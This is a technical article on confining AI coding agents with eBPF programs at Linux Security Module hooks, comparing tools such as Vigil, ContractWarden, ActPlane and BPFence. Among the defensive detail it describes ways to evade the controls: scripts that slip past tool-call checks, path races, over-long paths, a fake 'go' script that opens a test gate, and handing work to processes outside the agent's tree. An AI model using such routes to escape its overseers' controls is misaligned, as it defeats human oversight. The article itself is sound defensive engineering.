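# Kernel-Level Enforcement for AI Agents with eBPF and Linux Security Module Hooks: Performance Cost and Trade-offs

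## What are system calls, eBPF and Linux Security Module hooks?

Kernel-level enforcement limits what an AI agent can do on a Linux computer. Small programs inside the operating system's kernel check the agent's operations, such as opening a file, starting another program or connecting to a server, and block forbidden ones before they take effect. The agent's own code does not change. The method combines two separately developed parts of Linux: eBPF, which checks small programs before running them inside the kernel, and the Linux Security Module (LSM) framework, a set of points in the kernel where a security check can refuse an operation.

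The kernel is the part of the operating system that controls the hardware and the resources programs share, such as memory, files, processes and network connections. Ordinary programs run outside it, in user space, where the processor blocks direct access to disks, network cards and other programs' memory. A program that needs to read a file therefore has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The program puts the system call's number and arguments into processor registers and executes a special instruction that switches the processor into kernel mode. The kernel carries out or rejects the request, then returns control to the program with a result or an error code. Linux has a few hundred system calls. The three that matter most for an agent are `execve`, which runs a program, `openat`, which opens a file, and `connect`, which opens a connection, often to another machine.

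### One tool call, many events

The kernel handles an AI agent as a tree of ordinary processes. The root process is the harness, the software around the language model. According to *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that enforces agents' rules in the kernel, the harness keeps the agent's loop and session state, passes on the tool calls that the model requests, and returns the results. The model usually runs on a provider's servers and has no direct access to the user's machine, so the harness acts on the text that the model produces.

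Suppose the agent is working on a project written in Go and the model issues a one-line tool call, `go test ./...`, to run the tests. The harness creates a child process and runs a shell in it, and the shell runs the `go` program. That program reads the project's source files and starts a compiler process for each package whose stored result is out of date, then a linker, then the finished test program. If a library is missing, `go` connects to a server and downloads it. The test program opens its sample data, writes temporary files and may connect to a database on the same machine. Each of these steps reaches the kernel through system calls.

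Each new process also inherits its parent's user identity, so every process in the tree runs with the permissions of the person who started the harness. The kernel's ordinary permission checks would let the test program read that person's SSH keys (the files that grant access to other machines), because those checks don't distinguish between the agent and its user.

A tool-call guardrail is a check in the harness on the calls a model requests. It checks only the requested command, not the actions that follow when the command runs. This is enough for many purposes, such as holding back a command that contains `git commit` until the tests have passed. But the agent may have put `git commit` in a script earlier in the session, in which case the request names only the script. Zheng and colleagues give this as their example of an action that bypasses the tool layer. Subprocesses and compiled programs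 can bypass it in the same way. In the kernel, the commit appears as an `execve` of the `git` program, whichever script or shell started it.

The number of events behind a single request depends on the work. Sysdig, a company that sells kernel-based monitoring, reports about seven processes for every action an agent logs, according to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*. The figure comes from a product launch, with no sample size or description of the workload, so it is best read as an illustration. It also counts only processes. The number of file opens and connections would be much higher, which matters for the overhead of checking them.

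The kernel's record is fuller, but it doesn't include what an action means. An `execve` call isn't labelled "running the tests", so a kernel rule that requires tests before a commit has to name the exact command that counts as a test in that project. The difference between recording files, processes and connections and knowing the meaning of an action is called the semantic gap.

### How an eBPF program gets into the kernel

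A separate monitoring process could check these events in user space. Galletta (2026), in *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF*, argues against this because the machine has to switch to the monitor and back on every relevant event, and because an attacker may have time to change what the monitor approved before the kernel acts on it. Putting the check in the kernel avoids both problems, but a bug in kernel code can crash the whole machine. The usual solution is eBPF, which runs code in the kernel only after the kernel has analysed it.

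*Linux Security Module (LSM)*, an online tutorial from Engineering Everything with eBPF, contains a short program that illustrates the stages. The program, about twenty lines of C, is meant to stop anyone from opening `/etc/passwd`, the file that lists a machine's user accounts. A compiler turns the source into bytecode, instructions for a simple virtual processor with eleven registers and 512 bytes of stack. A loader, an ordinary user-space program, then passes the bytecode to the kernel through the `bpf` system call. The kernel lets only privileged processes load programs that can refuse operations, so an agent running as an ordinary user cannot load one.

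The verifier, a kernel component, then decides whether the bytecode may run. Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* describes two steps. First, the verifier examines the program's control flow and rejects the program if, for example, some instructions can never execute. Then it follows every possible path from the first instruction, simulating each instruction and recording what kind of value each register holds. If a register holds a valid pointer, the program may use it to read memory. If the program adds two pointers, the verifier marks the sum as a plain number, which the program can't use as an address. The documentation still says the first step rejects all loops, but newer kernels accept a loop if the verifier can establish that it ends. The tutorial's program uses a loop to compare a file's path with `/etc/passwd` character by character.

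The verifier also rejects programs that are too complex for it to analyse, which, as Galletta notes, limits what a security rule can compute.

The verifier protects the kernel from the program but doesn't check whether the program does what its author intended. The tutorial's code compares only the first eleven characters of the path, so it also blocks `/etc/passwd-`, the backup copy that many Linux systems keep beside the original. This mistake is harmless in a tutorial, and the verifier accepts the code because it is memory-safe. The verifier would also accept a memory-safe program that mistakenly allowed access to a forbidden file.

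Once the bytecode has passed verification, a just-in-time compiler in the kernel translates it into machine instructions, so it runs at about the speed of other kernel code. The loader then attaches the program to an event, and the program runs whenever that event occurs. The event determines what the program can do. Tracepoints are fixed markers that kernel developers have placed in the code, and an administrator can attach kprobes to almost any kernel function. Both serve mainly for observation, whereas an LSM hook lets the program refuse an operation. Galletta builds a rule language on this difference, and its compiler rejects any rule that orders a refusal at a point where the kernel can only observe.

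An eBPF program's own variables do not persist from one run to the next, so it stores any data it needs later in a BPF map, a data structure in kernel memory. A map can hold the list of protected files, so that an administrator can change the list without reloading the program, or a record of what each process has done so far. Several programs on different events can share one map. eBPF Docs, a reference site for eBPF programmers, describes maps as both a place to keep data between runs and the channel between eBPF programs and user space. The ring buffer is a special type of map for reporting, a fixed-size queue into which the eBPF program writes a record of each event. A user-space process later reads the records and writes the log, and the eBPF program can allow or refuse an operation without waiting for it.

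### The kernel's refusal points

The LSM framework determines where in a system call a security module can refuse access. *Linux Security Modules* (Wright, Cowan and colleagues, 2002) describes how the kernel handles a request to open a file. The kernel uses the file name in the system call to look up the inode, its internal record of the file, and checks for errors. It then applies the ordinary permission rules, which compare the user's identity with the file's owner, group and mode. The kernel calls the LSM hook only after these checks, just before the access itself, and the security module behind the hook either allows the access or makes the kernel return an error.

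When a Linux Security Module hook runs, the kernel has already turned the file name into an inode, so the module checks the object that the kernel is about to use. Earlier security add-ons for Linux put the check on the system call itself. This would have been simpler, but Wright and colleagues rejected it for three reasons. First, the file name is in the program's own memory, so another thread can overwrite it after the check and before the kernel reads it. This race can make the kernel open a different file from the one that was checked. Second, the check has to repeat the kernel's lookup of the file. Third, it may lack the context for a good decision.

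Hooks cover individual file operations rather than file access as a whole. For example, Wright and colleagues show a hook inside the kernel function that creates directories, just before the file system writes anything. A more general permission hook already existed on the same code path, but it did not receive the new directory's name or mode, and a rule about new directories might need both.

Most LSM hooks can only take permissions away, which suits an agent that starts with all of its user's permissions. If the ordinary permission checks deny a request, the kernel returns an error without calling the hook, so a module at that hook cannot overrule the denial. This also limits logging, because a program attached to an LSM hook cannot record attempts that failed before reaching it.

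The Linux Security Module framework only supplies the hooks, and security modules decide whether to allow each operation. The best known modules are SELinux, which labels processes and files and looks up each combination of labels in a policy, and AppArmor, which restricts programs by file path and other permissions. Several modules can be active at once, and the kernel calls them in the order set by its configuration.

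The LSM framework goes back to March 2001, when the US National Security Agency presented SELinux to the Linux kernel's developers. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, asked instead for general hooks on which any security model could build, according to *Linux Security Modules*, a technical report by Smalley, Fraser and Vance that is now part of the kernel's documentation. Several rival projects wrote the hooks together, and they entered the mainstream kernel in December 2003. eBPF grew out of the Berkeley Packet Filter, a small language for selecting network packets, and took its present form from 2014 on, with maps, the `bpf` system call and the verifier. In 2020, Linux 5.7 introduced BPF LSM, a feature contributed by Google that lets eBPF programs attach to LSM hooks.

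Before BPF LSM, an administrator could change SELinux or AppArmor policy on a running machine, but the code that interpreted the policy was part of the kernel. Anyone who wanted a different kind of rule, such as one that depends on which process started another, had to write a security module and build a kernel with it. With BPF LSM, an administrator can load the checking code itself into a running kernel. eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM* gives an example in which the kernel calls the `socket_create` hook when a process asks for a network socket, and the attached program's return value decides whether the process gets one. BPF LSM must be included in the kernel build, and `bpf` must be in the list of active security modules. On some systems, adding it to the list requires changing the boot settings and restarting.

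The Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs* presents the feature as a tool for system-wide policy. In the usual form of attachment, the program runs for every process that reaches the hook, so it must check whether the current process belongs to the agent. Processes unrelated to the agent therefore incur at least the overhead of that check.

### The reference monitor

Security engineers judge such a mechanism by a standard older than Linux. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, dealt with computers shared by people with different security clearances. The threat came from outsiders breaking in, but now also from users with legitimate access who could write and run arbitrary programs. An AI agent with a shell is in much the same position as those users, whether or not anyone intends harm.

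Anderson proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of what that program may do. The list is like a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations in the cells. Under ordinary Linux permissions, an agent and its user would share a row, but an LSM hook makes it possible to give the agent a separate one.

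The study sets three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking. It must be tamper-proof, because a check that the user can alter gives no protection. It must always be invoked, because any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard. And it must be small enough to analyze and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know it works in every case.

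A commercial system of the day, the Honeywell 635 running the GCOS III operating system, failed on all counts. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but when a program asked the operating system to do something, such as read from a disk, most of the operating system's code ran with that confinement switched off. Any checking then depended on the operating system itself, which had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

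An eBPF program at an LSM hook meets the "always invoked" requirement only if every route to a file or a connection passes a hook with a program on it. A sufficiently privileged process can detach the program or rewrite the map that holds its rules, so tamper resistance depends on the agent never gaining that privilege. A built-in security module, by contrast, stays in place once the kernel has registered it. Small size is the hardest of the three requirements to meet, because the checking program may have only a few hundred lines but relies on the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions.

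## How does an eBPF program block an agent's action?

An eBPF program blocks an action by returning an error code at an LSM hook. The kernel then abandons the system call and returns the error to the process. Suppose an agent runs `go test ./...` for a user called Ana, and one of the tests tries to read her private SSH key, `/home/ana/.ssh/id_rsa`, which a rule forbids the agent to access.

The test calls `openat` with a pointer to the file's path, which is stored in the test's own memory. The kernel copies the path into kernel memory and follows it one directory at a time, through any symbolic links, to the file's inode. The ordinary permission checks pass because the test runs as Ana, who owns the key. The kernel then prepares a `file` structure, its record of this opening of the file, and calls the `file_open` hook with a pointer to it.

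The eBPF program on the hook looks up the current process in a map. A process with no entry doesn't belong to the agent, so the program returns 0 and the open goes ahead. The test has an entry because each new process inherits its parent's. The program reads the file's device and inode numbers from the `file` structure and looks for the pair in a second map, which lists the protected files. It finds the pair, writes a record to the ring buffer and returns `-EPERM`, the kernel's code for "operation not permitted". The kernel then abandons the open and `openat` fails, so the test never gets the file descriptor it would need to read the key.

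```
at file_open(file, previous_result):
    if previous_result is an error:
        return previous_result
    policy = policies[current process]
    if there is no policy:
        return 0                        # not one of the agent's processes
    key = (device of file, inode of file)
    if protected_files[key] applies to policy:
        write (process, key) to the ring buffer
        return -EPERM
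    return 0
```

The check on `previous_result` follows the sample program in the Linux kernel documentation. Several eBPF programs can share a hook, and each receives the previous program's result so that it can return an earlier denial.

### Identifying the file

The program needs both the device number and the inode number to identify a file. A second version of the `/etc/passwd` example in Engineering Everything with eBPF compares only the inode number, which is 788319 on the tutorial's machine. Inode numbers are unique only within one file system, so that program would also block a file with inode number 788319 on another file system. AegisBPF, a security tool built on the same hook, stores both numbers, as does the research prototype described in *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu et al., 2026).

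A rule tied to the inode still works if the agent renames the file or adds a hard link to it. But many editors save a file by writing a new copy and renaming it over the old one. The new copy has its own inode, so the rule doesn't cover it. BPFence, Galletta's rule compiler, generates extra code to keep the stored identity current as processes create, rename and remove files. ContractWarden handles protected directories by listing the files already there. For files that appear later, it checks up to 32 levels of parent directories, so the rule doesn't cover new files nested more deeply.

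Comparing paths avoids stale inodes but can miss files with long paths. The tutorial's path-matching program has room for 256 characters and allows the open if the kernel can't fit the path. This doesn't affect a rule for `/etc/passwd`, but an agent could bypass a rule protecting a whole directory tree by creating folders with long names and moving a file into them.

### Vigil and the choice of hooks

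Vigil, a tool from the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research center, applies this method to command-line agents such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI. According to the institute's *Runtime security for AI agents*, Vigil attaches eBPF programs to three hooks. The program at `file_open` checks a map of blocked paths, and the one at `socket_connect` checks a map of blocked IPv4 addresses. The kernel calls the third hook, `bprm_check` (`bprm_check_security` in the kernel source), when a process is about to run a program, and the eBPF program there also checks the blocked paths. If any of the three finds a match, it returns `-EPERM`.

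When Vigil denies a connection or a new program, it prevents that action, which is what matters for safety, but it leaves an unused socket or a child process still running its parent's code. A process creates its socket before it calls `connect`. To start a program, Linux first uses `fork` to create a child process, then `execve` to load the program into it, so the child already exists when `bprm_check` runs. The Vector Institute's claim that a process never gets a file descriptor, a socket or a child's process number for something Vigil denies is therefore true only of files.

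A Vigil user writes the rules in a profile, which can deny paths such as `/root/.ssh/**` and list the commands and networks that the agent may use. The kernel maps in the published design hold only blocked entries. A user-space daemon checks events against the profile after they arrive through the ring buffer. If only the daemon checks the list of allowed commands, it issues a "BLOCK" verdict on an unlisted command after the command has started.

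Vigil's three hooks also miss some actions, since a process can delete or rename a file without opening it. ContractWarden uses ten LSM hooks. The table lists ContractWarden's main hooks, Vigil's `bprm_check`, and a few others from Galletta and Engineering Everything with eBPF.

| Action by the agent's process | LSM hook | Use in a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Open a file | `file_open` | Protect the contents of existing files |
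| Read or write through an open descriptor | `file_permission` | Check pipes, and sockets that a program uses like files |
| Create a file | `inode_create` | Keep new files out of a protected directory |
| Create a directory | `path_mkdir` | Keep new directories out of it |
| Shorten or empty a file | `path_truncate` | Prevent loss of contents |
| Delete a file | `inode_unlink` | Prevent deletion |
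| Rename or move a file | `inode_rename` | Check both the old and the new location |
| Change a file's permissions | `path_chmod` | Stop the agent from opening a file up to other users |
| Run a program | `bprm_check` | Block particular programs |
| Mount a file system | `sb_mount` | Block a common step in escaping from a container |
| Create a network socket | `socket_create` | Cut off new network use altogether |
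| Connect to a server | `socket_connect` | Block particular destinations |
| Send data | `socket_sendmsg` | Stop traffic on connections that are already open |

The choice of hook can determine whether a refusal comes in time. When a process opens a file that doesn't exist and asks the kernel to create it, the kernel does so before calling `file_open`. Refusing at `file_open` therefore leaves an empty file behind, while refusing at `inode_create` leaves nothing. Cui and colleagues saw this kind of leftover when they tested a fixed version of ActPlane against their own list of security properties, although they ran each test only once. Their tests of ContractWarden checked for changes on disk as well as error codes. In 30 runs, they found no forbidden changes after ContractWarden refused to let a process write, create, truncate, rename or delete files.

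### Controllable and observable events

Galletta calls an event controllable if an LSM hook lets a program refuse it, and observable if a program can only report it from a tracepoint or kprobe. A program on a tracepoint can't refuse an event because the kernel doesn't treat its return value as a decision. Galletta's explanation is that tracepoints fire after the event, but some fire before it. For example, AegisBPF attaches a program to `sys_enter_openat`, a tracepoint that fires at the start of the system call, before the kernel opens anything, and the program still can't stop the open. AegisBPF records a match there as an audit-only "BLOCK" event, which someone reading the log could easily mistake for a refusal.

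As a narrow exception, some kernels include a facility for testing error handling that lets a kprobe replace the result of functions on an approved list. That list is much shorter than the list of functions a kprobe can observe.

BPFence's compiler allows a refusal or a kill only if every event in the rule is controllable, and it treats rules with a deadline separately. For example, if a rule requires a process to close every file within five seconds of opening it, the kernel has no operation to refuse when the time runs out, so the rule can only raise an alert. If an author adds such a clause to a policy that kills processes, the compiler rejects the whole policy until the author changes its action to an alert or separates the clauses. Whether the compiler allows a refusal or a kill also depends on the kernel, because an event that has an LSM hook on one kernel may have only a tracepoint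 on another.

A rule that only raises an alert at a tracepoint can block the action if it is moved to an LSM hook. Falco, a widely used monitoring tool, has a standard rule that raises an alert when an untrusted program reads passwords or keys. Galletta rewrote it for the `file_open` hook with the same list of paths, so the kernel could refuse the read. He tried the new rule on one program that imitated an attack and one harmless program, and it blocked only the attack. The test shows that the change works, but one harmless program is too few to estimate how often the rule would interrupt ordinary software.

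### A check that the process can outrun

Even if a tool could refuse an open at the start of the system call, a process could bypass the check by changing the path afterward. For example, one thread calls `openat` on `/tmp/notes.txt`, and the tool allows the call. Before the kernel copies the path into its own memory, another thread overwrites it with the path of Ana's key, and the kernel opens the key.

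Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. The gap is short, but the process can try thousands of times, and each failed attempt is an ordinary open of `/tmp/notes.txt`. A normal build or test is very unlikely to exploit the gap by accident. The danger is code written to evade the check, which an agent might download or write after reading malicious instructions.

Copying the path before the check would not prevent every version of the race, because the file behind the path can change while the path stays the same. For example, one process could check that `/tmp/report` links to a harmless file, and another process could then point the link at the key before the kernel follows it.

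An LSM hook runs after the kernel has found the file, so changing the path text or the link at that point has no effect. Wright and colleagues also took care to keep pointers to user memory out of the hooks.

An eBPF program can still reintroduce the race if it bases a decision on text in the process's own memory, which LSM programs can read using functions listed in eBPF Docs.

### Refusing the action or killing the process

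A program at an LSM hook can kill the process as well as refuse the operation. BPFence kills the process with `SIGKILL`, which a process can't catch or ignore. The signal generally takes effect only when the process is about to return from the kernel to its own code, and by then a short operation, such as deleting a file, may have finished. A program that must prevent the operation therefore has to return an error too.

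A monitoring daemon in user space also has to kill the process, and it reacts even later because it must first receive the event through the ring buffer and then send the signal. The process keeps running in the meantime, and if it has read a key, it may already have sent the key to a server.

When an action is refused, the process receives an error and keeps running. In Ana's case, the test would probably print "operation not permitted", and the harness would return that message to the model with the rest of the test output. The model might then give up or try another way to reach the file. Killing the process stops it from trying again but may leave half-written files, and the harness can start a new process because it runs separately.

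Galletta uses both responses in his seven case studies. BPFence kills a process that reads an SSH key, connects to another machine's SSH port and then tries to run a program, a sequence typical of an attacker moving between machines. It refuses an unauthorized write to a protected system file without killing the process. Rules such as the SSH one depend on a record of the process's earlier actions, which the next section explains.

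### Other security modules still apply

BPF LSM can add restrictions, but it can't override another security module's refusal. For most hooks, the kernel stops at the first module that refuses, so if AppArmor comes before BPF LSM and blocks access to a file, the eBPF program doesn't run. If the eBPF program allows access, a later module can still block it. ContractWarden's `allow` setting therefore means only that ContractWarden adds no restriction of its own.

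An LSM module can grant access in one way, which Wright and colleagues kept for capabilities, the separate powers that together make up those of the root user. A process with the right capability can open a file even though it fails the ordinary ownership check. An eBPF program can't use this to widen an agent's access, because the capabilities module always comes first, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Linux Security Module Usage*, and the program can't overturn that module's refusal.

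According to eBPF Docs, return values have the opposite meaning when an administrator attaches a program to a single cgroup, a group of processes that the kernel manages together. In that case, 0 refuses an operation and 1 allows it. A program written for the whole machine uses `return 0` to allow an operation. If someone reused it for one cgroup without changing that line, it would block every operation it was meant to allow.

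### Tying the policy to the agent

The kernel has no built-in way to identify an agent, so the policy must recognize the agent's processes some other way. The user ID is the simplest option but usually the worst, because it works only if the agent has its own account. One program in Engineering Everything with eBPF blocks socket creation for user 1000, which is normally the first human account on a desktop Linux system. That rule makes `ping` and `ssh` fail for the person as well as the agent.

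Vigil follows the process tree instead. The profile names the agent's main program, such as `claude` or `gemini`. When a process starts a program with that name, Vigil adds the process ID to a map. Vigil also adds any child created by a process in the map, and it removes each process when it exits. The kernel reuses process IDs, so without this removal an unrelated program could match an old entry.

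The Vector Institute describes this map as a filter on the events that Vigil reports, and does not say whether Vigil also uses it to decide which processes to block. If it doesn't, a rule against reading SSH keys applies to every process on the machine, including the user's own SSH client. Matching an agent by its program's name would also miss a renamed copy.

Cgroups make it harder to lose track of an agent's processes, because children start in their parent's cgroup. A program attached to that cgroup runs only for the processes in it, so the check doesn't run for the rest of the machine. The agent must not have permission to move its processes to another cgroup. AegisBPF instead exempts a list of cgroups and restricts everything else.

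ContractWarden uses task storage to attach the policy to the kernel's own record of each process. The kernel discards the policy along with the record, so a new process that reuses the same process ID doesn't inherit it. When a process forks, a small program copies the policy to the child, and running a different program with `execve` doesn't clear it. Threads of one process share a single copy. Background processes may continue after the main agent exits, so ContractWarden also keeps the process tree in a cgroup and removes the task's policy only when the cgroup is empty.

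All these methods lose track of work that the agent hands to a process outside its process tree. If the agent asks a background service to start a program, that program is the service's child and doesn't inherit the agent's policy.

### The launch gate

A correct policy can still fail if it is applied after the agent starts running. Suppose a launcher starts the agent and then writes its process number into a map. The agent may already be running on another processor core, and it could open Ana's key before the entry exists. It could also start a child process, which would inherit no policy and remain unrestricted even after the launcher registers the parent.

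Vigil avoids this gap if its daemon is already running, because the kernel reports the new program before the program executes its first instruction. Vigil recognizes an agent when it starts, so an agent that started before the daemon is harder to recognize.

ContractWarden holds the agent back until its policy is in place. The policy is a "contract" that marks each declared file or directory as allowed, denied or readable without later network access. A model may suggest the contract, but a person has to confirm every entry. The launch then proceeds as follows:

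1. The launcher creates a child process that waits on a special file descriptor, the gate. The child has not yet run any of the agent's code.
2. The launcher gets a pidfd for the child. This is a file descriptor that always refers to that one process, even if the kernel later reuses its number.
3. The launcher sends the pidfd and the contract to a privileged daemon.
4. The daemon checks who sent the request and whether the pidfd matches the process number. It then writes the file rules into the kernel's maps and attaches the policy to the child.
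5. The daemon reads the policy back from the kernel to confirm that it is there.
6. The launcher opens the gate, and the child starts the agent.

If any step fails, the child stays behind the gate and the daemon undoes its changes. Cui and colleagues tested this with six invalid or deliberately broken setups, and the command did not start in any of the 30 repetitions.

The gate protects the start of a session but not later rule changes. An update can involve many map entries, which the daemon writes one at a time, so eBPF programs that run during an update may apply a mixture of old and new rules. Cui and colleagues propose writing the new rules to a second set of maps and switching to it by changing a single entry.

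Galletta's BPFence daemon loads its eBPF programs and fills in their list of targets before attaching them. The programs start checking as soon as the daemon attaches them, and with an empty list they would apply to every process on the machine. A kill rule could then end processes that have nothing to do with the agent.

### What the machine has to provide

Vigil needs no code changes in the agent, as the Vector Institute advertises. Kernel enforcement also requires no edits to the kernel's source code, and no rebuild if the distribution's kernel already includes BPF LSM. However, the machine's configuration may still have to change, so the broader claim that kernel enforcement works without modifying the agent or the operating system is true only of source code.

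The kernel must be version 5.7 or later and be built with `CONFIG_SECURITY` and `CONFIG_BPF_LSM`. Tools often need a newer kernel. AegisBPF lists 5.8 as the minimum for the ring buffer, so Vigil's stated minimum of 5.7 looks too low if Vigil uses the ring buffer to report events. ContractWarden also depends on task storage, pidfds and cgroup v2, and was tested on Linux 6.15 and 7.0.

The list of active security modules, which an administrator can read in `/sys/kernel/security/lsm`, must also include `bpf`. According to the Linux kernel documentation, security modules are not ordinary modules that an administrator can load at any time, despite their name.

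Adding `bpf` in the boot settings can turn off other security modules. Vigil's installation instructions set the boot option to `lsm=bpf`, which replaces the existing list of modules. On a system that relies on AppArmor, following these instructions would turn AppArmor off. The safer approach in Engineering Everything with eBPF is to copy the existing list and add `bpf`, but the sample line misspells `landlock` as `ndlock`. A reader who pasted it would lose Landlock, a module that programs use to restrict themselves.

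The kernel must also supply type information, called BTF, that describes the layout of its data structures. The position of a field in the `file` structure can differ between kernel versions. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a program can declare only the fields it uses, and BTF allows their positions to be adjusted for the running kernel. This is how one compiled Vigil program can work on several versions of Ubuntu. The verifier also uses BTF to check each access.

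Finally, someone with administrative rights has to load the programs. Vigil's commands start with `sudo`, and AegisBPF needs the `SYS_ADMIN`, `BPF` and `PERFMON` capabilities. On a personal Linux machine, the owner can do this with an administrator password. A customer who rents only a container usually can't, because the container shares a kernel that the provider controls.

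## How can the kernel enforce rules that depend on earlier actions?

Zheng and colleagues took two rules from the instructions that open-source projects write for coding agents: run the full test suite before committing, and keep data read from `.env` off the network. A `.env` file holds a project's settings, often including passwords. An eBPF program can't enforce either rule by looking at a single event. The `execve` call for `git commit` doesn't show whether the tests passed, and the `connect` call gives a destination but not which files the process has read.

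The kernel therefore has to store information in a BPF map at the earlier event and look it up at the later one. The test rule only requires the kernel to remember the order of events, but the `.env` rule requires it to follow data from one process to another.

### Remembering the order of events

A test run from this morning doesn't cover code that the agent wrote this afternoon, so "before committing" has to mean "after the last change to the code". ActPlane, the system that Zheng and colleagues published in June 2026, has a rule language that can express this. For Ana's Go project, the rule might be:

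```
source CODER = exec "claude"

rule tests-first:
    kill exec "git" "commit" if CODER
    unless after exec "go" "test" exits 0
           since write "**/*.go"
    because "Run the tests first."
```

The first line labels any process that runs `claude`, and its child processes inherit the label. The `unless` clause is a gate, a condition that lifts the prohibition. In principle, one stored bit is enough to track whether the condition is met. When a `go test` process exits successfully (code 0), an eBPF program sets the bit to 1. When a process writes to a `.go` file, the bit is reset to 0. `git commit` is killed unless the bit is 1. Without the `since` line, one successful test run would allow every later commit in the session.

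The gate's reliability depends on its patterns. The command `go test -run NoSuchTest` runs no tests and still exits with 0, so it opens the gate. A change to a database script doesn't close the gate, because the rule covers only `.go` files. If the agent edits a file while the tests are running, a pass on the old code would also allow the commit, because the gate opens when the test process exits.

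### Following data with labels

To enforce the `.env` rule, the kernel attaches labels to processes, files and connections. A label means that information from a given source may have reached the object. Each label is stored as one bit of a number. ActPlane and ContractWarden use 64-bit numbers, but four bits are enough for an example.

Let `0001` mean "may contain data from `.env`" and `0010` mean "may contain data from `customers.csv`". Process A is a setup script that reads `.env` and writes a temporary file. Process B is a report script that has already read `customers.csv`. It reads the temporary file and then tries to connect to a server.

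| Event | Calculation | Process A | Temporary file | Process B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | `0000` | `0000` | `0010` |
| A reads `.env` | `0000 OR 0001` | `0001` | `0000` | `0010` |
| A writes the temporary file | `0000 OR 0001` | `0001` | `0001` | `0010` |
| B reads the temporary file | `0010 OR 0001` | `0001` | `0001` | `0011` |
| B calls `connect` | `0011 AND 0001 = 0001` | `0001` | `0001` | refused |

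A bitwise OR gives 1 in every position where either number has a 1. When a process reads a file, the kernel uses OR to add the file's labels to the process's labels, and when a process writes to a file, the kernel adds the process's labels to the file's. OR never turns a 1 into a 0, so labels only accumulate. If B then read a harmless file with the labels `0000`, it would still have `0011`.

When process B tries to connect, the program at the `socket_connect` hook uses a bitwise AND to check the `.env` bit. The bit is set, so the program returns `-EPERM` and the connection fails. Process B never opened `.env` itself, so a rule that tracked only which process had opened the file would have allowed the connection.

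Zheng and colleagues define a label to mean that information may have reached the object through a channel the kernel programs observe. A security rule also depends on unlabeled objects having received none of that information, which is true only if the programs cover every channel. ContractWarden covers ordinary files, pipes and Unix-domain sockets (connections between processes on one machine). Cui and colleagues found that the version of ActPlane they tested didn't pass labels across Unix-domain sockets, although they ran that test only once. If A had sent the settings to B through such a socket, B would have kept `0010` and the connection would have gone ahead.

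Labels also exist only in kernel memory, so restarting the machine clears them. A temporary file on disk may survive the restart with the password still in it.

### ActPlane: rules that the agent writes

Zheng and colleagues have the agent translate instructions such as "run the tests" into commands such as `go test`, because it has already read the project. Each rule has a source, an operation, an effect, a reason and, if needed, a gate.

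Rules have three possible effects. `block` refuses the operation at an LSM hook before it happens, so the agent can try something else. `kill` ends the process from a tracepoint after the operation, which is too late to stop a forbidden write. The delay probably doesn't matter for `git commit`, because the operation is loading `git`, and the signal should arrive before `git` runs any of its own code. `notify` allows the action and sends the agent a message, which suits an instruction such as "regenerate the code after changing the schema".

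The kernel stores the rules as compact tables and reports only the number of the rule that matched. A user-space program looks up the reason and writes it to a file, and the harness can then pass it to the model. The model then receives "Run the tests first" instead of "operation not permitted".

An agent that can write rules might also try to weaken them. ActPlane prevents this with policy domains, each of which covers a tree of processes:

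```
policy(D) = policy(parent(D)) + local(D)
```

Suppose Ana loads the `.env` rule and the test rule before the agent starts. The agent later starts a sub-agent to write documentation and adds a rule that the sub-agent may write only to `docs/`. The sub-agent has to obey all three rules, while the main agent has to obey only Ana's two.

The kernel checks each policy change that an agent submits. It accepts new rules, new labels and narrower scopes. It rejects any change that would remove an inherited rule or alter its effect, and any new label that would open an inherited gate. This check does not cover the events that open a gate. ActPlane identifies programs by name, so an agent might be able to open Ana's gate by running its own script called `go` that does nothing and exits with 0.

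The protection a rule gives depends on when it is loaded. Rules loaded before the agent starts apply even if an attacker takes control of the agent. Rules that the agent writes later only help a cooperative agent avoid mistakes, since a hijacked agent could choose not to write them. Gates are not yet fully supported in these later rules, so a rule like `tests-first` may have to be loaded before the agent starts.

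### ContractWarden: a person decides for each file

ContractWarden, published in September 2026, has a much smaller language. A person confirms the contract before the launch gate opens, and the contract has only three options for each listed file or directory: `allow`, `deny` and `no_egress`. With `no_egress`, the agent can read `.env` and use its settings locally, but any process that may have received the data loses network access.

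The state of each process or file has two parts. `L` is a 64-bit number with one bit for each task that ContractWarden is supervising, and `E` is a single bit that means "no network". When data moves, the kernel combines both parts with OR:

```
(L1, E1) joined with (L2, E2) = (L1 OR L2, E1 OR E2)
```

A child process starts with its parent's state. State also passes from a process to the files it writes and from a file to the processes that read it. ActPlane has a bit for each source of data, whereas all of ContractWarden's `no_egress` files share `E`. With ContractWarden, the kernel therefore can't determine which secret a process has read, and it can't permit one destination and refuse the rest.

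ContractWarden is stricter about when it checks the network. Suppose Ana's test program connects to a logging server as it starts and reads `.env` a second later. `E` is still 0 when the program connects, so the kernel rightly allows the connection. The kernel doesn't call `socket_connect` again when the program sends data over the open connection, so a check at that hook alone wouldn't stop the program from sending the password. This can happen without an attacker, because web and database libraries routinely keep connections open for reuse. A process using UDP, the protocol behind most internet address lookups, can send data without calling `connect` at all.

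ContractWarden checks when a process creates a socket, when it connects and every time it sends. It also checks the ordinary `write` call, which works on sockets as well as files. In tests by Cui and colleagues, a program could send on an open connection until it read a protected file, and then every send failed. The version of ActPlane they tested did not check sends.

### BPFence: rules with a precise meaning

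Galletta's BPFence, which will appear at the 2026 CCS security conference, has a language for describing sequences of events. In it, a version of the `.env` rule looks like this:

```
let env_read = happened(read("/home/ana/shop/.env"))

policy keep_env_local {
    apply to pid action deny
    forbid connect(_, _) when env_read
}
```

The compiler produces one eBPF program for the file hook and one for the network hook, and the two share a map. When a process reads `.env`, the first program sets a flag for that process. When the process calls `connect`, the second program finds the flag and blocks the connection. Child processes receive a copy of their parent's flags.

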